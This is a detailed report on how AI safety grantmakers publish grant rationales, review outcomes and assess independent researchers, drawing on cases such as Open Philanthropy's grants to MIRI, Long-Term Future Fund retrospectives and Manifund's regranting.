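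But a project that was refused because it was weak has an incentive to blame politics or scope, and it may not know the real reason. Nottingham mentioned that the director of the Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, said he didn't know the funder's criteria. A donor can ask a project where it has applied and exactly what each funder said, then ask the funders whether they assessed the work. If a funder confirms that the project was out of scope, she can return to her original estimate of 40%. If nobody will comment, her estimate should fall between 14% and 40%, depending on how many applications that funder usually reads.

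## Published reasons for grants

A grant rationale is a funder's published explanation of why it made a grant, written before the results are known. It differs from an announcement, which describes only what the money is for, and from a retrospective, which describes the results. Donors can often read why a fund supported a project, but they can't always find out why it rejected one.

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) is a short notice of a $500,000 grant to MIRI. It gives the date, sum and purpose, mentions "strong reservations", and refers readers to Open Philanthropy's grant page, which explains in several thousand words why Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's research and still made the grant. MIRI (2016) announced the same grant as its largest to date.

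### What a full rationale contains

A full rationale has six parts. A fund that gave $100,000 to the invented nonprofit Harbor Evals might write something like this:

| Part | What the fund might write about Harbor |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Regulators will require Harbor's tests, and companies will hold back models that fail them |
| Case against | Companies may train models to pass the tests without making them safer |
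| Evidence on the people | Two outside researchers reran Harbor's last tests and got the same results |
| Counterfactual | No other funder has offered to pay, and Harbor would otherwise drop the project |
| Size of the grant | $100,000 pays for one engineer, and Harbor couldn't train a second this year |
| Forecast | There is a 40% chance that a regulator will require the tests by the end of 2027 |

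A donor who finds the case against funding Harbor stronger than the fund did can decide not to give, even if she trusts all of the fund's facts. The counterfactual helps her guess whether another funder would give less because of her gift. She can later compare the forecast with what happened because it has a date and a probability, whereas almost any result would have fit if the fund had only called Harbor "promising".

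### How much each funder publishes

Open Philanthropy's early grant pages vary a lot in how much they explain, even for grants of the same size. *Future of Life Institute General Support* covers a $100,000 grant and includes a rationale and some reservations about the institute's plans. The page for a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts has a few sentences on what the group would work on but doesn't explain why the grant was made. This was a discretionary grant that renewed earlier support, which may explain why the page is so short.

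In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers published detailed write-ups of individual grants, often including their doubts. Most later entries have one line on the recipient and purpose, and the fund explained only a small minority of its grants. A former manager's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* refers readers to the full public list of grants. Donors can use the list to see what the fund supported, but not to judge how its managers think.

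Longview's public reports contain more detail. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) covers five grants worth $562,000 from the fund later renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund, with a short description of each project and a quoted reason from Longview. Longview gave $110,000 to two Harvard professors who study how AI models work internally, citing "excellent reviews of their prior work", but the report doesn't identify the reviewers or describe what they wrote. Some entries cover what would have happened without the grant. For example, Longview chose a biosecurity workshop partly because the host, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had no other money for it. No entry includes a case against the grant or a forecast, although Longview prepares both for the rich donors it advises.

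The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the recipients and amounts of its grants. It shares its judges' anonymous comments with applicants but not with donors, so Mowshowitz's posts are one of the few public sources on what a judge thought.

| Funder and publication | Detail | Reasons in favour | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, MIRI (2016) | Several thousand words | Yes | Yes |
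| Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts renewal | A few sentences | No | No |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | Long write-ups | Yes | Often |
| Long-Term Future Fund, later years | Mostly one line per grant | Rarely | Rarely |
| Longview, 2023 fund report | A few paragraphs per grant | Yes | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Recipients and sums | No | No |

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI

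Few people had the background to judge MIRI's research, so Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new hire would contribute. All five belonged to "agent foundations", MIRI's mathematical research on how a highly reliable AI should reason.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four papers. The advisers included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on logical induction, was unwritten and still confidential, so only one adviser and one staff member, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

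The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper stood out. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

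MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their verdicts are weak evidence. For example, if such a reviewer would be unimpressed by 90% of poor research and 70% of good research, one unimpressed reviewer should cut the odds that the research is good by only about a fifth. Open Philanthropy seems to have taken this point seriously, since it called its view of MIRI's agenda tentative. It also noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

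Open Philanthropy had several reasons to make the grant anyway. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when very few others were thinking about it, and had helped other useful researchers and groups get started. Its unusual pessimism about standard safety methods added variety to a small field. Its research might improve, particularly as some of its staff were moving towards machine learning. Part of the grant also compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

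Open Philanthropy's case against funding MIRI was partly that it remained unconvinced by MIRI's core work after a great deal of effort. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to be associated with it.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. At the upper figure, MIRI would stop prioritizing fundraising and hire as fast as it could. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 because that amount best signalled its view that MIRI had substantial value but didn't merit full funding. This makes some sense for a funder whose grants other donors copy, though it is an odd way to set a budget, since the value of another researcher doesn't depend on what the grant signals.

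The page is weaker on what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most research would. It also reported that MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve and, for 2016, expected $1.6–2 million in other income and $1.8–2 million in spending. These figures suggest that the grant would mostly pay for growth, but Open Philanthropy didn't estimate how much other donors would have given toward that growth.

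The grantmaker also did not make a numerical forecast about MIRI's work. It wrote that it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. It would probably need a clearer case for the existing research, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new positive impact to renew at that point. These conditions are useful, but "impressive" is vague enough that two people could disagree about whether MIRI had met them.

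### What later grants to MIRI explained

Open Philanthropy's 2017 renewal was for $3.75 million, or $1.25 million a year, and came after one reviewer praised logical induction. Open Philanthropy wrote that this reviewer was interested in safety and that the machine learning community considered them outstanding. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic. It was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it thought there was now better support for the possibility that the research would be extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

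One enthusiastic review can reasonably count for more than one lukewarm review. With the invented figures above, a reviewer would be enthusiastic about 30% of good research and 10% of poor research, so an enthusiastic review triples the odds that the research is good. But four or five lukewarm reviews would cancel that out, and Open Philanthropy already had more than that. It was right to change its mind only if the new reviewer was a much better judge than the others, or if logical induction was much better than the earlier papers. Both are plausible, but the reviewer is anonymous, so a donor has to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment.

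In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. It explained in a few sentences that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. If the payments were spread evenly, MIRI received about $2.6 million a year while this grant overlapped with the previous one, roughly five times the 2016 amount.

Open Philanthropy didn't explain in 2019 whether MIRI had met the conditions from 2016. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new results secret, so outside reviewers could not easily have repeated the earlier review. Donors who still relied on the 2016 page would have found detailed reasons for a small grant but very little about why the funding had grown so much.

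### Why funders write less

The reason funders give most often is a lack of time, and each grantmaker handles a lot of money. In a 2025 job advertisement for its US AI policy work, Open Philanthropy expected a new employee to direct $10–30 million in the first year. A Coefficient Giving recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, suggests that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million, and plausibly more than $100 million. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on a rotating group of part-time grantmakers, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF*.

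If a grantmaker directs $30 million a year through 60 grants and spends four hours writing a public rationale for each, the writing takes 240 hours, or six working weeks. They could have directed about $3.6 million in that time, which matters if good projects are waiting for money. But explaining only the ten largest grants would take one week, and someone other than the grant's investigator can do the writing, as happened with the MIRI page. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to write little about small grants, but not about the largest ones.

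Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish criticism when the applicant is an individual. A public note that a young researcher seems careless could follow them for years. Organizations can usually withstand more public criticism. MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's page about their grant before publication, and Open Philanthropy published several reviews of MIRI's research without naming the reviewers. Letting a grantee read the draft may soften the criticism, though the MIRI page was still harsh. Privacy doesn't explain why a funder would tell applicants so little about why it rejected them.

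Political sensitivity gives funders the most reason to withhold details about lobbying grants, and much less reason to withhold them about grants for mathematics. Publishing which lawmakers a funder hoped to persuade, and how, would help the funder's opponents and embarrass the lawmakers.

### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, published seven essays on why funders neglect political advocacy. His group had ten staff, needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund had all refused to fund it. He wrote that he had never learned what standard the group had failed to meet, and asked how many bills, meetings or press citations a funder expected for $2 million.

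He ran the group and began the series with an appeal for donations, so he had an obvious interest. But he also printed some of the refusals, so readers can check part of his account. Longview told him only that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. It concluded that the group didn't meet an especially high standard for organizations whose donors get no tax deduction.

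This letter contained no scores or benchmarks, as he said, but his claim that no funder had offered specific criticism was overstated. Open Philanthropy had also published six considerations for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness. He knew roughly what it assessed, but not how it weighed each consideration or how far short he had fallen.

He proposed written scoring guides, which he had used for five years to help about 30 counties choose which homelessness services to fund. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Funders could overrule the total if they explained why. He estimated that 5% of a typical foundation's overhead would give Open Philanthropy at least $600,000 a year to spend on such scoring in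 AI governance alone.

One grantmaker objected that advocates would chase the score by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. The director replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and that nobody thinks food inspectors' checklists make restaurants worse. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a clean kitchen directly makes food safer, while a good meeting with a congressional aide may do nothing to reduce the risk from AI. Scores would still help an applicant see which judgement went against it and dispute it.

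### The staff census

The director also counted the professional backgrounds of grantmaking staff at the four funders above and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, using their online profiles. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, which made five:

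1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

He counted 19 researchers: 15 people with mainly research backgrounds, plus the borderline cases and three people from the group of ten, each counted as half. That gives 3.8 researchers for every advocate. He thought this helped explain why AI governance had, by his estimate, three researchers for every advocate.

The ratio ranges from 2.2 if all five borderline cases count as advocates to 8.6 if they all count as researchers. He also counted recent graduates as researchers, and when he couldn't tell which grant assessors worked on policy, he included all of them. Some may therefore have assessed technical research, for which a donor would want a research background. Even so, he found only one clear expert among people who decide on many political grants, which is a reasonable worry under any of these ways of counting.

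He also found almost nobody on the AI safety teams who had made grants outside effective altruism. Longview employed someone who had spent a decade making nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, but that person worked in a different Longview programme.

The director sent drafts of both staffing essays to all five funders a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but he thought none had answered his main points. One grantmaker warned that public complaints like his could make politically experienced people less willing to join. In the comments, someone involved with the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that very few qualified people want to make grants full-time. Part-time staff take as long to assess but work far fewer hours.

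Another commenter was wary of donating to a group that so many informed funders had refused, because funders have strong reasons not to publish their criticisms. The director answered that he would probably have accepted the refusals if someone had told him whom he had offended or why his proposals were unrealistic. A former employee later offered a partial explanation, saying that the group had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles, and lost two founding members early. After talking to people who knew the funders, he came to give these mistakes more weight, though he still thought the bar for advocacy was too high. A funder could have told the director about the hiring problems in a short private note before the money ran out.

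### What funders publish in 2026

Coefficient Giving has since looked for more people with political experience. In March 2026, it was advertising for one or two policy advisers from a range of political and professional backgrounds to join an eleven-person team, which planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This partly answers the complaint about staffing, but more experienced staff won't necessarily publish more of their reasons.

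Founders Pledge explained its 2026 grants without giving the case against them, as Longview did in its 2023 report. In a discussion of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, one donor wrote that Coefficient Giving and Longview often explain their decisions, but in less detail than he would like. He found their explanations worth reading, although he often disagreed with them.

Older rationales may also be getting harder to find. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site whose summaries seem to be machine-written, the link to Open Philanthropy's 2019 MIRI page now leads to a general page about Coefficient Giving's funds. Coefficient Giving may have moved the text, but a donor who follows an old link may need to look for an archived copy.

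## Checking grants after the results are in

A retrospective assesses a grant after its results could be known. Suppose a fund gave Harbor Evals $100,000 for an engineer to build new tests. Two years later, a reviewer can ask whether Harbor built the tests, whether they were any good, and whether Harbor would have built them without the grant. Harbor's website will probably show that the tests exist. Judging their quality requires someone who understands AI testing, and judging the grant's effect requires guessing what Harbor would have done without it. Most published retrospectives in this field do little more than check that the work exists.

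Funders in global health can check their grants much better than AI safety funders, who have nothing like a count of vaccinated children to start from. GiveWell reviewed its first $17 million grant to New Incentives, which rewards caregivers who bring children to be vaccinated. The programme had reached roughly twice as many children as expected, at about half the cost per child, and GiveWell concluded that it had saved around 8,000 lives. GiveWell now does such reviews routinely, and one researcher mentions in its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) having led five of them.

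### Whether the work was done

The most systematic public check of an AI safety funder's grants, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), is five years old. It covered the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. The April round was larger, with $875,150 for 21 grantees, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, consulted few other people, and compared what he found with the grant's purpose.

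| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but his own table gives 11 successes out of 23, or 48%. He skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. His range fits if he counted those five in the total but not as successes, since 11 of 28 grants is 39% and those 11 received 33% of the money.

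The six grants with very little information affect the success rate more. It was 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

He shared his verdicts on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but published only two, as examples. He thought a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that some of his verdicts might be wrong. These are good reasons, but without the verdicts donors can't check what he counted as a failure. He could have published totals for each type of grant, such as research or events, which would have avoided most of the harm, although some types would have included very few grants.

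A funder can also ask its grantees what happened. Scott Alexander did this for ACX Grants, his small-grants programme, which has spent about $3 million on projects mostly outside AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has 73 numbered entries, most in the grantees' own words. Alexander got no update from 13 of the 40 projects in the 2021 round or from 4 of the 33 in the 2024 round, so grantees seem less likely to reply as time passes. Some of his emails had gone to spam. One grantee who didn't reply now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires, but Alexander could find no trace of two other projects. A missing answer is therefore only weak evidence of failure.

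The answers grantees do send are biased too, because they choose what to mention. Alexander was most impressed by his lobbying and advocacy grantees, but he wondered whether lobbyists are just better than scientists at sounding successful. He couldn't always get a second opinion either, because the only evaluator he trusted to understand one biology start-up's results had recently founded a competitor.

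Critics outside a fund tend to pick out its failures. In June 2024, *Review of Past Grants* examined a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund had made two years earlier to Lone Pine Games, a video game company. The grant was for a game about the stop button problem, which is that an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. The reviewer found no mention of the game online except in the fund's records. The company had released one earlier game, a city builder, and had since abandoned it.

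The fund manager who had done most of the assessment agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it today. But he said most early-stage projects end this way, and that the fund had approved the grant when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find. Another manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund had not made later payments depend on progress. Doing so might have helped, but the manager estimated that agreeing on criteria could double the time needed to assess an application.

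The review is good evidence about this one grant, but it doesn't show how often the fund's grants fail. Its author mentioned numerous other cases, "many even worse", without listing them.

### Whether the work was any good

One of the two verdicts Sempere published was on a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI safety. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, although his figures give about 8 cents. He rated the grant more successful than expected. He wrote that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure.

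Commenters on *Review of Past Grants* had the same problem with Universal Paperclips, a game about AI that did get finished and had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter thought it was a good game that explained the ideas faithfully, but knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety work because of it. Another knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. A third had played it before reading the book that persuaded them to prioritise AI risk, and thought the game had made the book easier to understand. Nobody had surveyed the players, so the commenters' views depended on whom they happened to know.

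Alexander had this problem even with a project that had delivered what it promised, a published survey on whether people find it ethical to infect volunteers to test vaccines. In the Astral Codex Ten updates, he praised the paper but couldn't say whether it would change anyone's mind or lead to more such trials. He was most ambivalent about his science grants because many had produced papers, but he found it hard to tell whether the papers had changed anything useful.

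Alexander tried to value the whole programme, as a sanity check rather than a real estimate. Start-ups that came out of ACX Grants were worth roughly $50 million. An early investor usually gets about 5% of a company, which would make his share $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants were for start-ups, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they were worth four times as much, or $10 million. That is more than three times what the programme cost, but much of the start-up value came from a single company, and the calculation doesn't test the assumption that the charitable grants did as well.

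### Whether the grant caused it

Manifund's best-known success is its start-up grant to the research group Timaeus. In late 2023, four people with Manifund budgets gave a total of $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues, who wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. This line of research studies how structure forms inside an AI model during training, especially the points at which it changes abruptly. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025) describes the grant alongside others that had worked well and some that had been a poor fit.

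The team clearly did the work. It founded Timaeus, published numerous papers with collaborators, held a conference, and gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The quality of the work is less certain. Richardson thought the team had shown that the approach was worth pursuing, but he said he wasn't well placed to judge its chances himself and gave weight to endorsements from two respected researchers.

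The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave the team $500,000, and Richardson thought the team would probably have got this kind of money without Manifund's help. He claimed only that Manifund had helped Timaeus start several months sooner and on a firmer financial footing. Hoogland agreed that the team had started months earlier than it otherwise would have, and was "pretty sure" that the grant had also helped with later funders, because they could see who was backing the work.

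Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the team would have found other money four months later, and a 20% chance that it would have given up. Over the first two years, the expected effect of the grant was:

0.8 × 4 months + 0.2 × 24 months = 8 months of work

Crediting Manifund with everything Timaeus did in those two years would overstate the grant's effect by a factor of three. Eight months of a good research team's time may still be excellent value for $143,200, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund can also claim credit for some of the same work.

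The people making these judgements had ties to the grant. Richardson had recently joined Manifund, and his post asked donors to support its 2025 programme. He called his own views low-confidence. Evan Hubinger, one of the four funders, had previously mentored Hoogland. That relationship probably improved the original decision, since Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other funders didn't, but it makes him a less independent judge of the project's outcome.

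Another of his examples is the 2024 edition of Gavin Leech's index of technical research. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000. People with Manifund budgets gave him $9,000, which was enough for the basic version. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 after reading about the project in a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. The total was $9,000 more than Leech's highest request, and the excess went towards the 2025 edition, but each donor could say they had funded the 2024 index.

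Manifund has a better case that its grants helped ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. ChinaTalk had been running on $35,000 a year when two people with Manifund budgets began funding it, giving $37,000 in total. One of them thought philanthropists were avoiding the subject, partly for political reasons. An extra year's budget is likely to matter to a project that other funders avoid. The newsletter has since grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, although rising public interest in Chinese AI may explain some of that.

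Funders who care only about visible success will tend to back projects that need them less. In the Astral Codex Ten updates, Alexander was disappointed to find that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. One of his best results came from Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology that lets egg producers avoid killing male chicks. It already had money from Open Philanthropy, and Alexander wondered whether his grant had made as much difference as one to a less obvious applicant would have. Sempere likewise found that grantees with experience in the work they proposed had done significantly better. Grantmakers could raise their success rate by choosing more such people, but other funders would have supported many of them anyway.

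### Forecasts that grantmakers scored themselves

A grantmaker can make later checking easier by writing down what it expects. Open Philanthropy's staff could add predictions to their internal case for a grant, each with a probability and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results across all of Open Philanthropy's causes. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 of them were ready to score. Staff had judged 743 of these true or false, marked 115 as not assessed, and left 487 overdue.

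Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability someone gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

The staff's predictions scored only a little better than always saying 50%, but their probabilities were mostly well calibrated. For example, events they considered 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. The clear exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them. The bigger weakness was resolution, which measures how well predictions separate events that happen from events that don't. Staff could not often tell in advance which predictions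 would come true. When about half of the predicted events happen, the Brier score equals 0.25 minus resolution plus a penalty for poor calibration. Prieto put resolution at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so the penalty was only about 0.004.

Staff spent very little time on most forecasts, often seconds or minutes, so the score doesn't show how well they could predict with more effort. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have given themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Staff also often waited until a grant came up for renewal to score its predictions, so the scored predictions weren't a random sample.

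Even if every forecast of this kind were correct, a donor still wouldn't know a grant's impact. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee would hire certain staff, whether a trusted expert would call its work "very good", and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, but none of them covers what would have happened without the money.

### Why there is so little outcome data

Funders often have more information than they publish. Long-Term Future Fund grantees sent progress reports every six months, so the fund already had much of the information it needed for a retrospective. In the discussion of the video game, one of the fund's managers agreed that it should publish more evaluations. He said the fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and thought finding a better approach should probably be a priority for the next half-year.

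The fund closed two years later, and *Closing the LTFF* doesn't report how its grants turned out. The announcement says the successor has a new name because the old fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Some of those people still make grants elsewhere, so the results would still be useful. According to EA Funds, the successor has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, but these will come too soon after the grants to include many results.

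Coefficient Giving publishes examples of its successes but no overall success rate. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive admits struggling for years to describe its track record crisply. Before the organization changed its name, staff compiled a list of its biggest wins, including global health grants that have saved over 100,000 lives. Such a list shows donors what a funder can achieve, but not how many grants it made to achieve it.

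Cost is part of the explanation. Commenters on *Review of Past Grants* suggested spending between 2% and 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. Two percent of that is about $243,000, or roughly $740 a grant, which might buy a day or two of a skilled reviewer's time. For most grants, that would be enough time to establish whether the grantee had done the work, but rarely enough to judge how good it was. One commenter proposed a cheaper method, in which an automatic form shows grantees their original application and asks how well they met its aims, with random audits to encourage honest answers.

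Outsiders can't fully make up for what funders don't publish. In the period that Bergal and colleagues cover, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly, so a reviewer working from the public list would miss those grants.

### How many grants a comparison needs

Even complete data might not show which of two funders chooses better. Suppose 5% of one funder's grants are great successes and 10% of another's are. The second funder is twice as good at finding them, which would matter a lot to a donor.

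If each funder makes *n* grants, the gap between their observed success rates will be about 0.05 on average, but it will vary by chance with a standard error of:

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / *n*] = √(0.1375 / *n*)

Under the usual 5% test, a gap counts as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test (80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

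*n* = 2.80² × 0.1375 / 0.05² ≈ 430

A donor would therefore need results for about 430 grants from each funder. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant its regranting programme had made by mid-2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) adds 42 grants to the 73 projects in Alexander's updates.

| Record | Grants |
|---|---|
| Needed from each funder | about 430 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026 | over 820 |
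| Manifund's regranting programme | 331 |
| ACX Grants, three rounds | 115 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | almost 90 |
| Sempere's sample | 23 |

A comparison needs two funders, and only the Long-Term Future Fund has made enough grants. Its long record partly makes up for the other funder's shorter one. If 5% of its 820 grants and 10% of Manifund's 331 were great successes, a reviewer who assessed every grant would have almost an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But Manifund's grants went to only 201 projects, because several people there often support the same one. Counting each project once lowers the chance to about 60%. The reviewer would also have to find out what happened to every grantee and apply the same definition of a great success to all of them.

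A small sample of grants can easily mislead a donor about which funder is better. With 23 grants from each funder, as in Sempere's review, a donor should expect about one great success from the worse funder and two from the better one. The worse funder would do at least as well 36% of the time. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made about 15 grants each, so a donor can't tell from their hit rates which of them has the best judgement.

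Comparing funders on more common outcomes takes far fewer grants. If 40% of one funder's grantees and 60% of another's finish what they proposed, about 95 grants from each are enough to detect the difference. A funder could collect that many results in a year or two and use them to spot applicants who never deliver. But a fund can have a high completion rate and still miss the rare projects that account for most of the value in early-stage grantmaking.

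A longer record may be out of date by the time it is available. At its pace in 2022 and early 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund needed about 21 months to make 430 grants, and the last grantees would then need a couple of years to produce results. By then, the grantmakers may have left, and the projects they chose between may differ greatly from those then seeking funding.

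## Judging independent researchers who apply for grants

An independent researcher gives a grantmaker much less evidence than an organization does. Harbor Evals has published reports, hired its staff through interviews and attracted other funders. A recent graduate who wants funding to study AI safety for six months may have only a course project. No institution has vetted them for this work, and they may have no supervisor to notice if they go off track. The grant is also too small to justify a long investigation. At $100 an hour, the 50 hours Omega spent on Redwood would cost $5,000, a third of a $15,000 grant.

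Grants to individuals can also be legally complicated. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund writes that many legally complex grants, such as those to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. He found that this increasingly affected which grants he was willing to consider.

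### What the grants pay for

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) reports 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, averaging $34,600. Many were stipends for a few months of research or study. Others covered only expenses, such as $11,300 for the computing needed to fine-tune language models. The successor fund also supports individuals, and its grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, according to Giving What We Can.

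To set a stipend, managers at the Long-Term Future Fund often estimated what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry and took 70% of that. Someone who could earn $150,000 a year would get $105,000, or $52,500 for six months. If the applicant had asked for roughly that much, the manager approved the request. Otherwise the manager considered adjusting it, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund wanted people to be able to leave industry without a huge sacrifice, but it also wanted to discourage anyone looking for easy money.

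One manager, Oliver Habryka, thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees because they pay for their own health insurance and similar expenses. By that standard, a grant worth 70% of an industry salary is equivalent to an employee's salary at 50–58% of the industry level. A reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead, since most individual grantees seemed to do academic research. One reply was that universities partly compensate professors with prestige and job security, which a grant can't offer.

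### From application to decision

An assessment begins with a quick screen to remove unsuitable applications. Figures in *May 2023 to March 2024*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, imply that the fund rejected 153 of 825 applications at this stage.

Each remaining application then went to one manager, who read it in detail and often interviewed the applicant or asked follow-up questions. Past work is usually the best evidence, because it shows what the applicant can do without much help. Joseph Bloom asked for $50,000 to spend six months researching how a model trained to choose actions works internally. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, had seen Bloom's first results and thought the write-up was solid. A reference also ranked Bloom among the top three participants in a training course.

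References matter more when the manager can't judge the work. Habryka knew relatively little about Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research and had found nobody who could explain it simply. He recommended $100,000 anyway, mostly because of good references and her contributions to online discussions. Another $167,480 grant went to four people without an established research record. Larsen was much more enthusiastic about them because Colin Burns, whose paper they wanted to extend, had given them a strong reference. Relying on references is sensible, but it favours applicants who already know respected researchers.

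Interviews and test tasks are less informative than they seem. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* points out that even a long interview or work trial covers only a few hours of someone's work. An applicant may do well on a coding test because they have just solved a similar problem, or do badly because the interview is too early in the morning. A new researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing is hard to test, because almost everyone starts with poor ideas.

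The manager in charge then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then rose to 2.5 and reached 2.9 by August 2023. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had voted independently and discussed applications until they agreed.

One manager guessed that he and his colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness explicitly for only 5–20% of grants. Another usually compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much, he asked whether three such grants would do more good.

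These scores are less precise than the threshold makes them look. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a senior researcher who compared early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers' promise. The average rating barely changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the fund's scores, which also span ten points, were equally unstable, an applicant half a point below the threshold would have about a 36% chance of later scoring above it. The true figure may be lower, because averaging several managers' scores should reduce the error and some of the changes in the junior researchers' ratings probably reflected real improvement.

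The fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, although one applicant emailed twice in four months without getting a reply. EA Funds calls fast replies a top priority for the successor fund, but gave no target at launch. The fund did not publish how many hours its managers spent on each step. For comparison, first-round reviewers for Berkeley's PhD programme in AI are expected to spend around 10 minutes on each application.

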